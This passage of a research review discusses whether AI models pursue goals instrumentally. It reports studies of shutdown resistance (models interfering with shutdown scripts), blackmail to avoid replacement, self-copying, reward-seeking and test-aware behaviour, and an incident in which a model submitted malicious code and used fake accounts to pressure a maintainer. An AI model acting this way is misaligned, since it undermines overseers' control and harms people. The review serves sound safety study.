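A model could rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and it predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's text won. The model had ranked that outcome high or low. Three other models judged the texts without seeing the prompts.

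Texts written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since texts written with a plain appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to what the sponsor would pay for. When that was something clearly harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no sponsor in the prompt.

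A utility function describes these models quite well, but they don't seem to use it as a goal, at least in this test. This illustrates the distinction between satisfying the axioms and being goal-directed. But the models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and writing one short text gave them little opportunity to plan. An agent working for days with real tools might behave differently.

### Staying on and gaining leverage

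Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means to an end. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings, and stated how likely each start was to lead to each ending. The more capable the model, the more closely its utility for a starting situation matched its utilities for the endings likely to follow. But the match was poor when the stated probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work reduced the chance of a promotion. The models therefore seem to have relied partly on what they already knew about which things are useful, not only on the stated probabilities.

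The same rankings give mixed support to Bostrom's list of convergent means. More capable models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, as Bostrom would predict. But they were also more averse to gaining power by force, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not increase with capability. These results come from the models' answers to questions, which are weaker evidence than their behavior.

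Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested how models behave when facing shutdown in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model worked through simple maths problems on a computer and learned partway through that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. In later experiments with other models, the highest rate of interference was 97%.

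The prompt's wording had a large effect on these rates. Models resisted more when the prompt said they would never run again. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering once its instructions said that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Some of the resistance therefore came from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

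Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known test of this kind, covered 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Many models did this even when the replacement did not conflict with any goal they had been given. Instructions not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

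Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced. The rates therefore don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

The benchmark in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of behaviour. In one case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself without being asked.

A more recent case took place outside a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario in which the model was told that its target was a real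 person with no part in the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their conduct had improved.

The fake accounts are a clear example of gaining influence over someone as a means to something else. The model's safety does not seem to have been at stake, so the case is not evidence about survival.

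### Chinese and American models on the same tests

If convergence depended on a Western idea of agency, Chinese models might behave differently. Several of these studies tested both Chinese and Western models, and the table gives results from three of those studies.

| Test | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Further choices that a fitted ranking predicts (Zhou and Ackerman) | GPT-5.4 Mini 94.3% | Six models, 93.4% to 95.6% |
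| Ladder comparisons that never dip, with reasoning (Ajavi and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 80.1%, GPT-5.4 58.6% | GLM-4.5 70.7% |
| Blackmail when facing replacement (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4 96%, GPT-4.1 80% | DeepSeek-R1 79% |

The Chinese models' scores are close to the American models' scores or fall between them. Wang and colleagues, whose 20 models included five from China, also found similar preferences across developers. They ranked ten kinds of question by how much each model preferred to answer them, and the rankings for a typical pair of models had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was lower for work tasks, at about 0.5 to 0.6, where models of similar capability tended to agree with each other.

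These studies do not cleanly compare cultures. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models become alike because developers train them on much of the same text. Chinese and American developers also use similar methods, including rewards for answers that people prefer, so a Chinese model trained this way on a great deal of English text is not a sample of Chinese thought. None of the studies included a model trained to honour relationships in Metz's sense.

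Researchers can make a better comparison by keeping the model the same and changing the language of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked events in much the same way in every language. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, used tests from cultural psychology and found that both GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, put more weight on relationships and context when answering in Chinese than in English. The two findings are compatible, because a model could describe people as more connected in Chinese and still prefer the same events.

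Asking a model to answer as a person from a particular country works poorly. Khan and colleagues tried this for 15 countries and compared the models' answers with those of real people. With one prompt, the difference was about six times the difference between people in different countries. With a prompt optimized by a program, it was still almost twice the difference between countries. A model's answers as a Nigerian or Japanese respondent are therefore weak evidence of how a machine with Nigerian or Japanese values would act.

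### Optimization or imitation

Researchers explain the blackmail and the resistance to shutdown in two main ways. One is that training rewards success, so it strengthens whatever helps a model succeed, including continuing to run and removing obstacles. The other is that models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people threatening others to save their jobs or lives, and reproduce that behavior in similar situations.

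If optimization causes this behaviour, it should increase during reinforcement learning and appear even in situations unlike any human story. If models are imitating people, the behaviour should depend on how closely a situation resembles a human conflict, and it should differ between models trained on different texts.

Whether optimization or imitation causes the behaviour matters for the dependence claim. Optimization could lead a machine from any culture to seek the same means, provided its developers trained it hard enough to succeed. If the cause is imitation, the behaviour depends on what people have written, and training on different writing might produce less of it.

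In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue for imitation as the explanation. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational models theory, which describes four basic ways in which people relate to one another. In communal sharing, people treat what they have as belonging to the group. In authority ranking, some lead and others obey. In equality matching, people take turns or return favours, and in market pricing, they deal in prices and proportions. Sornette, Lera and Wu describe blackmail as a mixture of authority ranking and market pricing, because one person has power over another and names a price for silence. They place it on a continuum with ultimatums, unequal treaties and coercive labour.

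On this account, language models are usually cooperative because most human writing describes stable, cooperative relationships. Training on human feedback strengthens this tendency but doesn't remove the other patterns models learn from human writing. When a scenario gives a model a secret, a threat and no easy way out, the model draws on what people have often done in that position.

This account explains why Anthropic's email scenario produced blackmail in particular. It also complicates a simple contrast between relational and Western agents, since coercion is a way of relating to people and Fiske's four relational models are meant to describe every society. But Sornette and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. Most people facing dismissal don't resort to blackmail, and Sornette and colleagues don't predict how often a language model should. They also describe language models as selecting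 actions that work under particular constraints and rewards, so their explanation still involves some optimization.

Some of the evidence for optimization comes from following one model through its training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. All the versions had started from the same human writing, so imitation alone does not explain the change. The experiment did not test whether the model would protect itself.

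*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training episodes. If they all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward only 10 times, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000 episodes. Developers want varied training because it makes a model useful for many tasks (more "retargetable"), so they may be encouraging these general strategies without intending to.

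Behavioural tests give mixed evidence on whether models resist shutdown because they are imitating fiction. Palisade's maths problems contain no betrayal or secret, so the interference there looks more like a habit of finishing tasks. But models resist more when they read that they will never run again, and imitation explains this more easily, because permanent shutdown sounds like death and the permanence makes no difference to finishing the maths problems.

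In Anthropic's scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had been acting out a story, one would expect more blackmail when it treated the situation as invented. A model that had learned to please its graders would behave well when it suspected a test. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. In the UK incident, the model attacked even after learning that its target was real, which also counts against the role-playing explanation.

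Some model preferences are hard to explain by reward. Wang and colleagues offered models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models chose the shorter version more often for dull work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This aversion was stronger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained models to avoid dull work, which they have reason to reward because customers want it done. The aversion could plausibly come from imitating human writing, in which people complain about boredom.

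Both explanations can also be true of the same act. A model might learn from novels and news reports that blackmail exists and when people use it, and learn from reinforcement to look for whatever completes the task. In that case, removing stories about blackmail from the training text would make blackmail less likely, but the model would still look for other methods.

### Prompting a model with Buddhist ideas

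If models imitate what they have read, an idea from another tradition might change their behavior without new training. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding Buddhist principles to prompts for GPT-4o. They want machines to hold their goals loosely, watch their own reasoning, see no firm boundary between self and others, and care for all beings. They hope eventually to build these principles into a model's training and design.

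The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful prompts, and had another language model score the safety of the answers. They compared the plain requests with six contemplative prompts, one of which combined all the principles. Most of the contemplative prompts raised the scores significantly. A later version of the paper gives the effect as d = 0.96, which means the average score rose by almost one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average answer with the prompt scored higher than about 83% of answers without it.

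Laukkonen and colleagues also had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the neighbours' choice about repairing their canal. The contemplative prompts increased cooperation and the players' joint reward, with an effect size of d > 7. In psychology, 0.8 counts as large. The figure is so high partly because d divides the change by the usual variation between runs, and a language model may do nearly the same thing every time. If a prompt raised cooperation from 30% to 65% and the runs varied by only 5 percentage points, d would be 7. The result therefore shows that the prompts had a very reliable effect, but it doesn't mean they made the models seven times as cooperative.

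The design does not show that the Buddhist content made the difference. The safety test compared it with a request that had nothing added, so a secular instruction to think carefully and avoid harm might have worked as well. Zhou and Ackerman found that even telling a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better text 61.2% of the time. Training also rewards models for following instructions, so a model told to be compassionate should sound compassionate whether it is optimizing or imitating. Cooperation in repeated games is also hard to interpret, because even a selfish player may cooperate to avoid retaliation in the next round.

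Neither test gave the model a long task it could complete only by staying on. One could add the same prompts to Palisade's or Anthropic's scenarios, alongside a secular prompt of the same length, and see whether the model lets people switch it off. Even a good result would not show how long the effect lasts, since a user or another program can replace a prompt in seconds.
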